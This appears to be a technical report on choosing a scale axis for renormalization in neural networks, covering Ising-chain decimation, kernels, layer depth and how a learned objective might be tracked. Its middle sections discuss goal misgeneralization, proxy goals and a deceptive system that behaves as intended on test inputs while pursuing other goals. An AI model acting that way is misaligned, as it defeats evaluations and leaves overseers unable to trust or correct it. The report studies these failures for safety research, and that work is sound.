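# Choosing the scale axis for renormalization in neural networks: depth, width, training time or data

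## Renormalization and the choices it requires

Renormalization is a method from physics for replacing a detailed description of a system with a coarser one while keeping track of which details still matter. Physicists developed it for elementary particles, magnets and fluids. It explains, for example, why certain magnets and simple fluids follow the same power laws near their critical points, although their atoms have little in common. Since the 2010s, researchers have tried to apply it to artificial neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a very large number of parameters, values that are adjusted during training to fit examples. In both fields, the appeal is that most of the microscopic details might not matter, and a calculation could show which few do.

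Renormalization needs a scale axis, a quantity along which the description gets coarser. In a magnet, that quantity is distance. For a neural network, researchers have proposed layer depth, layer width, the number of training steps and the amount of data, along with more abstract orderings. The choice bears on AI safety because a trained network's learned objective, the goal its behaviour tends toward, may or may not gain importance as the description gets coarser. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) proposes basing tools for inspecting networks on renormalization, because it could bound how much the discarded detail can affect behaviour. If the objective were in the discarded detail and no such bound held, an inspection at the coarse level would miss it.

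### Removing every second spin

The standard teaching example is the one-dimensional Ising chain, a row of "spins" that each take the value +1 or −1. The probability of an arrangement is proportional to exp(K Σ sᵢsᵢ₊₁ + h Σ sᵢ). The number K sets how strongly neighbouring spins tend to agree. It is an interaction energy divided by temperature, so a large K means a cold chain. The number h is a magnetic field that pushes every spin toward +1. Both are couplings, meaning that each sets the strength of one effect in the description.

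Coarse-graining means ending up with fewer variables, by averaging over or removing the rest. In the chain one removes every second spin, a procedure that physicists call decimation. Simply deleting the spin would lose its influence on its neighbours, so one sums over both of its possible values instead. TU Graz's *Renormalization Group*, a set of lecture notes, carries this out in full. With no field, summing exp(Ks(s_left + s_right)) over s = ±1 gives 2 cosh 2K when the two neighbours agree and 2 when they disagree. A direct coupling K′ between those neighbours would give weights in the ratio exp(2K′) to 1. The two descriptions therefore match if exp(2K′) = cosh 2K, which rearranges to

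tanh K′ = (tanh K)².

The surviving spins now sit two spacings apart. Rescaling changes the units, here by halving all lengths, so that the thinned chain looks like the original with K′ in place of K. The renormalization flow is the path the couplings follow as this procedure is repeated. It runs from the most detailed description, the fine or ultraviolet (UV) end, to the least detailed, the coarse or infrared (IR) end.

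The formula means that a renormalization step changes the spacing and coupling of the surviving spins but not the correlations between them. In a chain without a field, the correlation between two spins R places apart is (tanh K) to the power R. At K = 1, spins two places apart have a correlation of 0.58, and after one step they are neighbours with tanh K′ = 0.58.

A weak field changes too. To first order the TU Graz formulas give h′ = h(1 + tanh 2K), so at K = 1 the field nearly doubles in the first step. Keçoğlu and Berker (2020), in *Across Dimensions*, give the reason. When the coupling is strong, the field on a removed spin adds to the field on a spin that stays, and when the coupling is weak, the removed spin's field has no effect on its neighbours. Iterating both formulas from K = 1 gives these values:

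| Steps taken | Coupling K | Correlation length, in current spacings | Weak field, as a multiple of its first value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.67 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 1.96 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.92 | 3.67 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.46 | 5.89 |
| 4 | 0.013 | 0.23 | 7.20 |
| 5 | 0.0002 | 0.11 | 7.39 |

The correlation length, roughly the distance over which spins stay aligned, halves at every step because the unit of length doubles. The field levels off at e² ≈ 7.39 times its initial value, h. By then the spins are practically independent, so their average alignment in a weak field equals the field, 7.39h. *Soluble Renormalization Groups and Scaling Fields for Low-Dimensional Ising Systems* (Nelson and Fisher, 1975) gives the exact average alignment of the original chain as h·exp(2K), which is also 7.39h at K = 1. Average alignment is the observable here, the measured behaviour that a coarser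 description has to preserve, and the flow preserves it exactly.

### Relevance depends on the fixed point

A fixed point is a description that coarse-graining and rescaling leave unchanged. With no field, the spin chain has one fixed point at K = 0, where the spins are independent, and another at K = ∞, where they all align. Any finite coupling K flows toward zero. The textbook *From Qubit to Qubit* (2026) explains that fixed points of this kind correspond to phases of matter. Their stability determines whether the system has a phase transition.

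Near a fixed point, a small change in the description is relevant if it grows under coarse-graining, irrelevant if it shrinks, and marginal if it keeps its size. Coarsening by a factor b turns a coupling g into g′ = b^y g, where the scaling exponent y is positive for a relevant coupling and negative for an irrelevant one. Holovatch (2018) shows in *Introduction to renormalization* that this power-law form follows from consistency. Coarsening twice by b must give the same result as coarsening once by b², and powers of b satisfy this requirement.

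Nelson and Fisher worked out the exponents for the aligned fixed point. Since K is infinite there, they tracked exp(−4K), which is zero at the fixed point and rises with temperature. Removing every second spin multiplies this quantity by 4 and the field by 2. Removing two spins out of every three multiplies them by 9 and 3. The exponents are 2 and 1 in both cases, so they do not depend on the size of the step. But an exponent means little unless we know which quantity it belongs to, because changing the variable can change the exponent. If Nelson and Fisher had tracked exp(−2K) instead, its exponent would have been 1.

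The uniform field is relevant, marginal or irrelevant depending on the fixed point. At the aligned fixed point it is relevant, with exponent +1. At K = 0 it is marginal, because its growth factor is exactly 1. When K is large and negative, neighbouring spins tend to point in opposite directions, and Nelson and Fisher found that the uniform field is irrelevant at the corresponding antiferromagnetic fixed point, with exponent −1. The relevant field there is a staggered one, which alternates in direction from spin to spin.

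The antiferromagnetic chain also shows how a badly chosen scheme can mislead. If every second spin is removed from a chain that alternates up and down, the remaining spins all point the same way. After one step the chain looks like an ordinary aligned magnet, and the uniform field starts to grow as if it were relevant. But the first step has already cut the field to a small fraction of its size (about 3.6% at K = −1), and the later growth never makes up the loss. Nelson and Fisher call such a variable "pseudorelevant". They instead removed two spins out of three, which preserves the alternating pattern, and they advise choosing a scheme that represents the behaviour of interest by a fixed point of the right character. A feature of a neural network that grows over a few steps of coarse-graining may be pseudorelevant in the same way.

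### The network's candidate axes

A neural network passes an input through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units, or neurons, which typically apply a simple nonlinear function to a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. Depth is the number of layers, and width is the number of units in a layer. Dataset size is the number of training examples. Each training step slightly adjusts the parameters in a direction meant to reduce the loss, a measure of the network's error.

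A kernel is a function K(x, x′) that measures how similarly the network treats two inputs (K here is not the Ising coupling). For networks with random parameters, it measures how much the outputs on x and x′ vary together across random draws of the parameters. One can split the kernel into kernel modes, which are independent patterns over the inputs, and rank them by eigenvalue, which is each pattern's weight.

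Kernels matter because very wide networks reduce to them. Radford Neal showed in 1996 that the output of a random network with one hidden layer approaches a Gaussian process as the width goes to infinity. Lee and colleagues extended the result to any depth in 2017, as *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks* (2025) recounts. In this limit, the outputs on any set of inputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution that the kernel completely determines. The limit is an idealization because it assumes far more units per layer than training examples, whereas in practice the two numbers are often comparable, according to *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks* (2025).

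Training introduces another kernel, the neural tangent kernel, which describes how adjusting the network for one input changes its output on another. In the infinite-width limit, with suitable scaling of the parameters, this kernel stays constant during training, which then amounts to regression with a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) describes this regime, called lazy learning, as one in which features change little. In feature learning, by contrast, training reshapes the kernel to suit the task.

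### Why a network has no ready-made scale

Distance gives the Ising chain a natural ordering because only neighbours interact. In *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?*, Roberts (2021) argues that space is a useful idea only because interactions are local. If things on the Moon and on Earth could affect each other as easily as things side by side, distance would mean nothing. Locality determines which variables to merge first. A lattice also has a shortest length, its spacing, and a longest, its overall size, so both ends of the flow are given in advance.

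The units in an ordinary hidden layer have no built-in spatial arrangement. Swapping two of them, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's function unchanged. In *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) wanted to merge neighbouring units in a network that learns addition modulo 97, so they first had to define which units were neighbours. For each pair among the 500 hidden units, they computed how strongly the two jointly affect the loss, then ordered the units so that strongly coupled pairs sat close together. Separation in this order gives a rough measure of distance. The closest 2.5% of pairs have a mean coupling 2.1 times that of the farthest 2.5%, while in a random order the mean coupling does not vary with distance. The decline is more gradual than in the Ising chain, where the coupling drops to zero beyond the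 nearest neighbour. Chen and colleagues also recompute the order for every network at every stage of training, so each set of distances applies only to one network at one stage.

Rescaling has the same problem. In physics, units determine how to re-express lengths and couplings after each step. The quantities in a network are dimensionless, and Greenspan and colleagues concede that the principles for an analogous rescaling are currently unknown. This affects any claim about relevance, because whether a quantity grows depends partly on the units used to measure it. Greenspan and colleagues also doubt that every adjustable quantity can serve as the scale axis. In their view, width and dataset size are control parameters, which select the flow a network follows but are not directions of coarse-graining.

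### Three questions for any scheme

Nature does not determine these choices, so each proposal must specify them. In *Wilsonian Renormalization of Neural Network Gaussian Processes*, Howard, Jefferson and colleagues (2024) ask three questions of any scheme. The first is what the scale is, which determines what gets averaged away and what stays. The second is what the finest theory is, meaning the description from which the flow starts. The third is whether the flow can be computed, or at least makes some quantities easier to compute. For the Ising chain, the scale is distance, the finest theory is the original chain, and the flow can be computed exactly.

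Work on neural networks makes these choices in different ways. An early line of work treats each layer as a coarse-graining of the data, with the data distribution at the fine end and the task-relevant features at the coarse end. Other work starts from the distribution of functions that random networks compute and uses the renormalization flow to handle departures from a Gaussian at finite width. A group of papers linking renormalization to Bayesian inference treats less data as coarser, with the model that generated the data at the fine end and a random network at the coarse end. Howard and colleagues average away the kernel modes that the network cannot learn from the available data.

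These choices can reverse which part of a function counts as relevant. The Bayesian flow toward less data preserves the part that is hardest to learn, while averaging away unlearnable modes preserves the learnable part. Calling a learned objective "relevant" is therefore incomplete without specifying the axis, the direction that counts as coarser, the fixed point and the observable.

Computing the flow is usually harder than the chain suggests. On a square lattice, removing half of the spins creates new interactions between next-nearest neighbours and among four spins at once, and each further step creates more. The TU Graz notes discard most of these and fold the rest into a single coupling, K′ = (3/8) ln cosh 4K. This gives an unstable fixed point at K ≈ 0.507, which corresponds to a real phase transition, although the exact value is about 0.441. A densely connected network is more like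 the square lattice than the chain, so computing its flow will probably require truncation too, usually without an exact answer to compare against.

### Implicit and explicit renormalization

A physicist decimates a magnet on paper, but a neural network can also carry out coarse-graining itself. Greenspan and colleagues use "implicit renormalization" for the coarse-graining that a network carries out during training or while processing an input. They use "explicit renormalization" for the coarse-graining that an analyst applies to the network afterwards.

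Their clearest implicit case is the diffusion model, an image generator that learns to reverse the gradual addition of noise. Noise level is the scale, and more noise is coarser because noise destroys texture before overall composition. They note that even this parallel is loose, because the model learns an approximately reversible process on individual samples, while a physicist's flow acts on a whole equilibrium ensemble. Their explicit cases include pruning or clustering neurons, keeping only the leading kernel modes, and sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's internal activity as a list of more readable features. Enlarging the autoencoder's list makes the description finer, so a single "scientist" feature may split into separate ones for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer.

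Every explicit method needs a cutoff, the level of detail beyond which it resolves nothing. Greenspan and colleagues argue that this cutoff should match the finest structure the network has learned. If it is too coarse, the analyst averages away a feature that the network uses, and the feature's disappearance is an artifact of the method. They also set the end of the flow by the scale at which behaviour is measured, because coarse-graining without a stopping point ends in noise. In the Ising chain, for example, the coupling K falls to 0.0002 after five steps, so almost nothing remains of the original interaction.

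Researchers who apply renormalization to neural networks hope to establish separation of scales, which means that fine details can vary without changing a chosen observable by more than a stated amount. To establish this, they have to perturb the part of the description they discarded and show that the behaviour stays within the bound, because truncating the description doesn't test it. For a learned objective, they also need an observable that would reveal a change in the objective.

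## Defining a learned objective whose relevance can be tested

We can follow a coupling along a flow because it has a numerical value, but we must first assign one to a network's objective. This takes some care because researchers define a network's objective in several ways, and the definitions can disagree in the cases that matter most for safety.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced much of the vocabulary. The base objective is the criterion that training applies to the network. If the trained network itself searches through possible plans for ones that score well on some internal criterion, that criterion is the mesa-objective. The behavioural objective is the goal that an ideal observer would infer from the system's actions. Every system has one, even a bottle cap, which perfectly optimizes the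 objective of behaving like a bottle cap. A behavioural objective is therefore only informative if it is much simpler than the behaviour it explains.

The toy case is an agent that earns reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. The goals "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward throughout training. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the two goals lead the agent to different places.

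Later definitions do not require an internal search. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that stay competent in a new environment but earn little reward because they appear to optimize something else. To define this precisely, they compare two explanations of the agent's path. One averages over possible reward functions and favours paths that score well on some reward, while the other averages over fixed policies that have no goal. If the observed paths are more probable under the goal-based explanation and the reward is still low, they classify the agent as pursuing the wrong goal. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add that the network must be capable of the intended task in the new setting, which they test by asking whether a little tuning would bring out the ability. They say they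 do not require the network to represent a goal internally.

Here, a trained network's learned objective is what its behaviour is directed at, as shown on inputs where pursuing the intended goal would lead to different behaviour from pursuing its substitutes, usually called proxies. To track this objective along a renormalization flow, one could measure that behaviour directly or look for a direction in the network's activations or parameters that represents the objective.

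### A difference in behaviour

The behavioural form needs inputs on which the goals disagree. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines such inputs for agents in simulated environments. A level, meaning one configuration of the environment, is distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the substitute goal falls short on the intended goal by more than a set amount C. It is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the substitute goal is also optimal for the intended one.

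We can then summarise the agent's choices on distinguishing levels as a number. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then tested it in a maze with a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned the colour more than the shape. Intermediate values can be meaningful too. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples, as well as shields that protected it from monsters. The training episodes were so short that monsters were almost always present. In longer episodes, where the monsters eventually died out, the agent's behaviour lay between "always prefer shields" and "prefer shields while there are monsters".

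This form works for any network, however it implements its goal, but it covers only the disagreements between candidate goals that somebody thought to test. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, ask whether a mouse in a maze is pursuing this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger. Each pair of candidates needs its own distinguishing inputs, and more candidates can always be added.

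*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) notes that, in the published examples, incompetence can also look like a different goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model navigate small grids. When they left a useless key in the grid, the model picked it up in 17% of its attempts, and 75% of its suboptimal moves went toward it. These counts could reflect either a learned preference for keys or a mistake about what the key was for.

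### A direction in activations

A unit's activation is its output on a particular input. The activations of a whole layer form a vector, and a direction in the space of these vectors is a weighted combination of units. If the vector's position along some direction predicted which goal the network would follow, one could identify the objective from the activations even on ordinary inputs, where the goals lead to the same behaviour.

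*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) reports a partial success with a model that controls a robot from images and instructions. Three combinations of the 1,024 activations in one layer distinguish four tasks with 71.9% accuracy, compared with about 25% for guessing. Replacing 2% of the activations with values from a different task did not disrupt the robot's movements. This suggests that the layer encodes the goal's identity separately from motor control. Neither result shows that those activations select the goal, and a direction that only correlates with the goal would be a poor choice to track along a renormalization flow.

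A single direction may also be too simple to represent the goal. Arghal and colleagues found that their model non-linearly encodes a rough map of the grid, including the approximate location of the goal. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the goal need not be fully inside the network. A mouse may find cheese by searching for something yellow, which works because the yellow things in its maze are cheese.

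These experiments also have a problem as a model for learned objectives: in both, the decoded goal is part of the network's input, so it differs from one run to the next. A goal acquired in training might be the same on every input, and then no activation would have to vary with it. A probe (a small classifier trained on activations) would have nothing to find within a single network. Researchers would have to compare networks, or stages of training, with different objectives.

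### A direction in parameters

Parameters do stay fixed from input to input. According to Shah and colleagues, misgeneralization becomes possible when two parameter settings both perform well on the training data but behave differently on the test data. The line from one setting to the other is a direction in parameter space. A small step along it may hardly change the predictions on training inputs but greatly change them on inputs where the goals disagree. Fisher information, which measures how strongly predictions change when a parameter changes, would then be small along this direction on the training data and large on the inputs where the goals disagree.

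The main weakness is that a direction found in one network may mean nothing in another, since hidden units have no fixed order. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and used a second classifier to predict each network's task from its raw weights. Neither a linear nor a non-linear classifier did better than chance. They conclude that networks do not encode goals directly and that most pairs of goals cannot be distinguished this way.

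That conclusion seems too strong. The weights determine the behaviour, so running each network on examples from both tasks should usually show which task it learned. The experiment does show that the information has no fixed location in the raw weights. A parameter direction is therefore better suited to following one network through training than to comparing networks trained separately.

Of the three forms, only the behavioural one measures what safety researchers worry about. It makes sense to treat behaviour on distinguishing inputs as the observable, and directions in activations or parameters as variables that might control it.

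### Why relevance needs an observable

A feature can be relevant to one class of behaviours and irrelevant to another, so Greenspan and colleagues ask the analyst to supply an observable and an error budget, which is how much the observable may change.

The information bottleneck compresses a variable X into a coarser version X̃ while keeping information about a second variable Y. The analyst must choose Y, because the method cannot rank features without it. The method minimizes I(X; X̃) − β I(X̃; Y), where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another, and a larger β keeps more detail.

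Kline and Palmer (2021), in *Gaussian Information Bottleneck and the Non-Perturbative Renormalization Group*, related the information bottleneck to renormalization when all the variables are Gaussian. Two successive compressions are equivalent to a single stronger one. Their values of b = β/(β − 1) multiply to give the value for the single compression, as length factors do in the Ising chain, although the data need not have a spatial layout. They also found that choosing a cutoff scheme corresponds exactly to choosing Y.

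Physicists rarely have to specify Y because they usually care about behaviour at long distances. *Relevance in the Renormalization Group and in Information Theory* (2020) proves that, for systems that a field theory describes, the features most informative about long-range properties are those that renormalization classes as most relevant. Networks have no such default, and the obvious substitute is average performance on the training data. That choice can determine what counts as relevant before any coarse-graining begins.

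### The two-feature example

A toy regression devised for this report shows how. Each input has two features, the intended feature x1 and a substitute x2. Both have mean zero and unit variance, and their correlation during training is 0.98. The target is x1. The model is a kernel regression with K(x, x′) = x1x1′ + x2x2′, so it can learn only weighted sums of the two features.

The kernel modes are the sum x1 + x2 and the difference x1 − x2. Their eigenvalues are 1 + 0.98 = 1.98 and 1 − 0.98 = 0.02. The target contains both, because x1 = (x1 + x2)/2 + (x1 − x2)/2. If the model learns a fraction L₊ of the sum part and a fraction L₋ of the difference part, its prediction is

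L₊(x1 + x2)/2 + L₋(x1 − x2)/2.

Now take inputs where the features conflict completely, so that x2 = −x1. The sum is zero and the prediction is L₋ times x1. L₋ is therefore the observable for the learned objective. It is 1 for a model that follows the intended feature and −1 for a model that follows the substitute. Here are four models that have all learned the sum part in full:

| Prediction | L₋ | Mean squared error in training | Prediction where x2 = −x1 |
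|---|---|---|---|
| x1 (intended feature) | 1 | 0 | x1 |
| 0.75x1 + 0.25x2 | 0.5 | 0.0025 | 0.5x1 |
| (x1 + x2)/2 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| x2 (substitute) | −1 | 0.04 | −x1 |

In training, the sum part carries 99% of the target's variance and the difference part carries 1%. An analyst who uses training error as the observable, with a tolerance of 0.01, could therefore discard the difference direction and report that nothing important was lost. But if the observable is behaviour on conflicting inputs, discarding that direction removes everything relevant to it.

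The information bottleneck gives the same reversal. Suppose the features are jointly Gaussian, which makes their sum and difference independent in training. If Y is a noisy copy of the sum, the difference carries no information about Y and disappears at every level of compression. If Y is a noisy copy of the difference, the sum disappears instead.

Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression*, give the general theory behind the example. Averaged over training sets of P examples, the learned fraction of a mode with eigenvalue η is Pη/(Pη + κ), where κ is the same for all modes. The difference mode has a much smaller eigenvalue than the sum mode, so its learned fraction is always smaller. The average learned function depends only on the training distribution. A change in the test distribution enters the theory through an overlap matrix,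 which measures how strongly each mode shows up in the test inputs compared with the training inputs. In the two-feature example, if x1 keeps its unit variance on the conflicting inputs, the matrix entry is 100 for the difference mode and 0 for the sum mode.

The formula keeps L₋ between 0 and 1, so on average the model can fail to separate the features but never gives the substitute more weight. Langosco and colleagues, however, expect substitutes to be easier to learn than the intended goal, for instance because they use simpler features. Giving x2 a much larger scale in the kernel would represent this. The leading mode would then be almost x2, and a model that had learned only that mode would predict about −0.98x1 on the conflicting inputs.

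### How little of the training signal separates two goals

The difference between two objectives can be a small part of the training signal because the objectives disagree only slightly or because they rarely disagree. In the two-feature example, the disagreements are mostly slight. With Gaussian features, x1 and x2 have opposite signs on about 6% of training inputs, usually when both are close to zero.

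Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy that pursues the substitute can pass training if distinguishing levels are rare. Suppose scores lie between 0 and 1 and a fraction α of training levels are distinguishing. The policy loses nothing on the other levels, so its average loss in training is at most α. If training accepts any policy within ε of the best possible score, and α is no larger than ε, this policy is acceptable. But if a fraction β of levels are distinguishing after deployment, it can fall short there by more than βC. The theorem does not establish how often training would find such a policy.

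A small share of the signal can be enough to learn from. In one of the games that Langosco and colleagues used, randomizing the position of the reward in 2% of training levels greatly improved the outcome. The share also depends on how the inputs are weighted. Abdel Sadek and colleagues analysed training in which an adversary picks the levels where the policy falls furthest short of optimal. A policy that ignores the intended goal then mostly meets levels that distinguish the two goals, and they prove that an idealized version of this training prevents the failure. The proof assumes that the reward is reliable on those levels and that training can reach them. Their practical versions helped but did not always succeed. Whether the difference between two goals is coarse or fine depends partly on the data distribution, so anyone testing relevance has to state which distribution they use.

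### Why an objective might be coarse

On the other hand, a goal that a network uses in many situations looks like a large-scale variable, because it affects all of them at once.

Hubinger and colleagues offer a simple model of why training might favour such a goal. Suppose that an environment has N kinds of situation, each needing a different policy, and that training has a total of P units of optimization to spend. (P here is unrelated to the number of examples.) Building a network that can do x units of its own searching costs f(x). Training spreads whatever is left over the N situations, while the network can apply its own search in full to each one. The total for each situation is

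(P − f(x))/N + x.

As N grows, the first term shrinks and the model increasingly favours internal search. Compression also favours search, since a general procedure for solving mazes can be shorter than a list of turns for one long maze. The authors call this a toy model with questionable assumptions. But if it is roughly right, diverse training produces networks in which one criterion guides behaviour everywhere, and a small bias in that criterion would skew every plan. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes a planner of this sort, in which a better world model could make matters worse by helping the system pursue the wrong goal more competently.

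The parallel is looser in language models. Greenspan and colleagues count setting, speaker and topic as coarse structure because they stay stable over long stretches of text while grammar and word choice vary. By that criterion, an objective that persists through a long task would also count as coarse structure.

Both sides could be right about different variables. The goal "reach the red door" has a part that the two candidate goals share, which guides behaviour in every training maze, and a part that separates "red" from "door", which training hardly affects. In the two-feature example, the shared part is the sum of the features and the separating part is their difference. Whether a network pursues some goal could then be a coarse fact about it, while which of two similar goals it pursues remains a fine one. This separation would break down if the network's internal search represented "red"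 and "door" very differently, because the difference could then be large in the activations while barely affecting the training loss.

Some of the researchers behind the renormalization agenda have left open whether notions as abstract as deception emerge naturally in a network's own representations, and whether renormalization could reliably detect them. Greenspan and colleagues nonetheless give deception as an example of the dangerous behaviour they hope to bound. A behavioural observable avoids part of this difficulty, because it needs only inputs on which a deceptive system and an honest one would act differently. However, such an observable is least dependable for deception. Arghal and colleagues note that a system with misaligned goals could behave as intended whenever doing so serves those goals. It may therefore behave as intended on the inputs chosen for the test.

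## Depth: treating each layer as a coarse-graining step

Depth is the most intuitive candidate for the scale axis. An image classifier starts from thousands of pixels and ends with a label, so it must discard most of the detail along the way. On this axis, the input is the fine end, the output is the coarse end, and each layer is one coarse-graining step.

### Stacked Boltzmann machines

*An exact mapping between the Variational Renormalization Group and Deep Learning* (Mehta and Schwab, 2014) made the idea precise for one kind of network, the restricted Boltzmann machine. This machine has a layer of visible units, which hold the data, and a layer of hidden units. Each unit takes one of two values, like an Ising spin, and connections run only between the two layers. The machine assigns each joint configuration a probability proportional to exp(−E(v, h)), where the energy E contains a bias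 for every unit and a weight for every visible–hidden pair. Training adjusts the biases and weights until the visible configurations are about as probable as they are in the data. The hidden units can then serve as the visible units of another machine, and repeating this step builds a stack of layers.

The physics side of the mapping is a method that Leo Kadanoff devised for systems whose spins cannot be summed out exactly. It couples the original spins v to a smaller set of new spins h through an adjustable function T(v, h). Summing over the original spins then leaves an energy function H′ for the new ones:

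exp(−H′(h)) = Σ_v exp(T(v, h) − H(v)),

where H is the original energy function. The physicist adjusts T to keep the free energy, a summary of the whole system's statistics, as close as possible to its original value. The step is exact when exp(T(v, h)), summed over h, equals 1 for every v.

Mehta and Schwab treat the visible units as the original spins and the hidden units as the new ones, and they set T(v, h) = H(v) − E(v, h). The sum above becomes Σ_v exp(−E(v, h)), which is the machine's distribution over its hidden units, up to a constant factor. The energy function of the hidden layer is therefore the coarse-grained H′. For the Ising chain, they build a stack in which each layer has half as many spins as the one below, and the coupling weakens from layer to layer exactly as it does in decimation.

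They also trained a stack with layers of 1,600, 400, 100 and 25 units on samples from a 40 × 40 Ising lattice slightly above its critical temperature. Each hidden unit came to depend on a compact patch of the lattice, and the patches grew from layer to layer, as they do when physicists merge blocks of spins. The architecture did not specify which spins were neighbours, but training included a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, which favours small groups of spins, though not necessarily adjacent ones.

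### What the mapping leaves open

Meeting the condition for an exact step does not guarantee that the hidden units coarse-grain the visible ones. With Mehta and Schwab's choice of T, the condition becomes Σ_h exp(−E(v, h)) = exp(−H(v)), so it holds whenever the machine reproduces the data distribution, whatever the hidden units represent. *Is Deep Learning a Renormalization Group Flow?* (de Mello Koch, de Mello Koch and Cheng, 2019) gives a counterexample, which multiplies the correct distribution for the visible units by the correct distribution for the hidden units. The product satisfies the equations that the mapping rests on, but its hidden units have no correlation with its visible ones, so they cannot be a coarse version of them.

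Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016) raise a more general objection in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* They argue that renormalization resembles supervised learning. The physicist decides in advance to keep large-scale features, just as someone training a supervised model specifies the answers it should learn. A machine that learns only to reproduce its data is not told which features to keep.

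Lin and colleagues give the example of a family of random images with brightness φ at each point. The energy function is a sum of terms in which y₀ multiplies φ², y₁ multiplies the squared gradient of φ, and y₂ multiplies the square of its second derivative. Replacing each block of b × b pixels by its average turns yᵢ into b^(2−2i) yᵢ, so the scaling exponents are 2, 0 and −2. With blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, y₀ grows 64-fold, y₁ stays the same and y₂ shrinks 64-fold. Lin and colleagues call both y₀ and y₁ relevant, although y₁ is marginal by the usual definition. If two classes of images differ only in y₂, block averaging nearly erases the difference. A network trained to separate those classes would have to preserve this fine texture through to its last layer, because nothing else distinguishes them.

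De Mello Koch and colleagues also tested whether a trained stack behaves like a renormalization flow. Its hidden units had the expected local patches, but temperature did not change as it would under renormalization. Temperature is a relevant coupling in the two-dimensional Ising model, and when they averaged blocks of spins it roughly doubled at each step, from about 2.3 to 4.8 to 11. In a stack of three trained machines, samples at the critical temperature stayed near it in the first layer, became much hotter in the second and did not change in the third. Inputs that started at 2.7 cooled between the second and third layers. The stack had trained only on critical samples, which might explain its behaviour on the warmer ones but not why the critical ones stopped heating up. Growing patches are therefore weak evidence that a network renormalizes its input, because a stack can have them even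 when its couplings do not change as renormalization requires.

### How layer statistics flow in a random network

In *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, a book based on research with Boris Hanin, Roberts and Yaida (2021) make the network's output the observable, which avoids the question of which features to keep. They consider all the networks that random draws of the weights could produce, before any training. The full description is the joint distribution of the preactivations (the weighted sums that enter each unit's nonlinear function) in every layer. They sum out one layer at a time, starting with the first, until only the output is left. The same calculation shows the effect of adding another layer.

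For very wide layers, the kernel is all one has to follow. It obeys the recursion

K_next(x, x′) = C_b + C_W ⟨σ(z) σ(z′)⟩.

Here σ is the nonlinear activation function that each unit applies. C_b is the variance of the biases, which are constants added to each weighted sum, and C_W is the number of incoming connections times the variance of the weights. The angle brackets denote an average over Gaussian preactivations z and z′ whose covariance is the current layer's kernel.

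The most common choice of σ is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. This halves the average square, so for a single input the recursion is K_next = C_b + (C_W/2)K. When C_b = 0, the kernel stays constant only if C_W = 2. If C_W is 1.8, it shrinks by 10% per layer and is about 38,000 times smaller after 100 layers. If C_W is 2.2, it grows about 14,000-fold over the same depth.

Differences between inputs also grow or shrink from layer to layer. Roberts and Yaida define one growth factor per layer for differences in the size of two inputs and another for differences between inputs of equal size. When the second factor is below 1, the network is in its ordered phase, and different inputs produce increasingly similar activations. When it is above 1, the network is in its chaotic phase, and nearly identical inputs drift apart until their similarity is lost. Both phases make deep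 networks hard to train. The boundary between them is the line in the plane of C_W and C_b where the second factor is exactly 1. Roberts and Yaida require the first factor to be 1 as well, which for the tanh activation function leaves a single point, C_W = 1 and C_b = 0. C_W and C_b are control parameters here because they have the same values in every layer.

Even at the critical setting, the activation function determines which properties of an input survive through the layers. In a deep tanh network, the kernel approaches 1/(2ℓ) at layer ℓ, regardless of the input's size. The relative difference in size between two inputs shrinks like 1/ℓ, while the angle between them holds steady if they start close together. A ReLU network preserves size exactly, but the angles shrink.

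The two-feature example shows why this could matter for objectives. Take the input (1, 1), where the intended feature and its substitute agree, and the input (1, −1), where they conflict. The two are at right angles. At each ReLU layer, in the limit of infinite width, the angle θ changes according to

cos θ_next = [sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ]/π.

In an untrained ReLU network, the angle falls from 90° to 29° after 10 layers and to about 5° after 100. In an untrained tanh network, it stays at 90° at any depth because tanh is symmetric around zero. The difference between agreement and conflict is therefore irrelevant along depth in the ReLU network and marginal in the tanh network. Neither result reflects a goal, since these networks have not learned one, but the architecture may make the distinction between two goals easier or harder to learn during training.

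Some details of the network fade with depth. Roberts and Yaida found that activation functions fall into a few classes, and that functions in the same class behave alike in deep networks, much as different magnets do near their critical points. For tanh and similar functions, the leading behaviour of the kernel depends only on the first three coefficients of the function's power series around zero.

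### The ratio of depth to width

At finite width, each random network has a slightly different kernel. The four-point vertex V measures this variation. If every layer has n units, V/n is the variance of the kernel from one random network to another, and it is also the leading departure from a Gaussian distribution. For a single input, Roberts and Yaida derive the recursion

V_next = χ² V + C_W² (⟨σ⁴⟩ − ⟨σ²⟩²),

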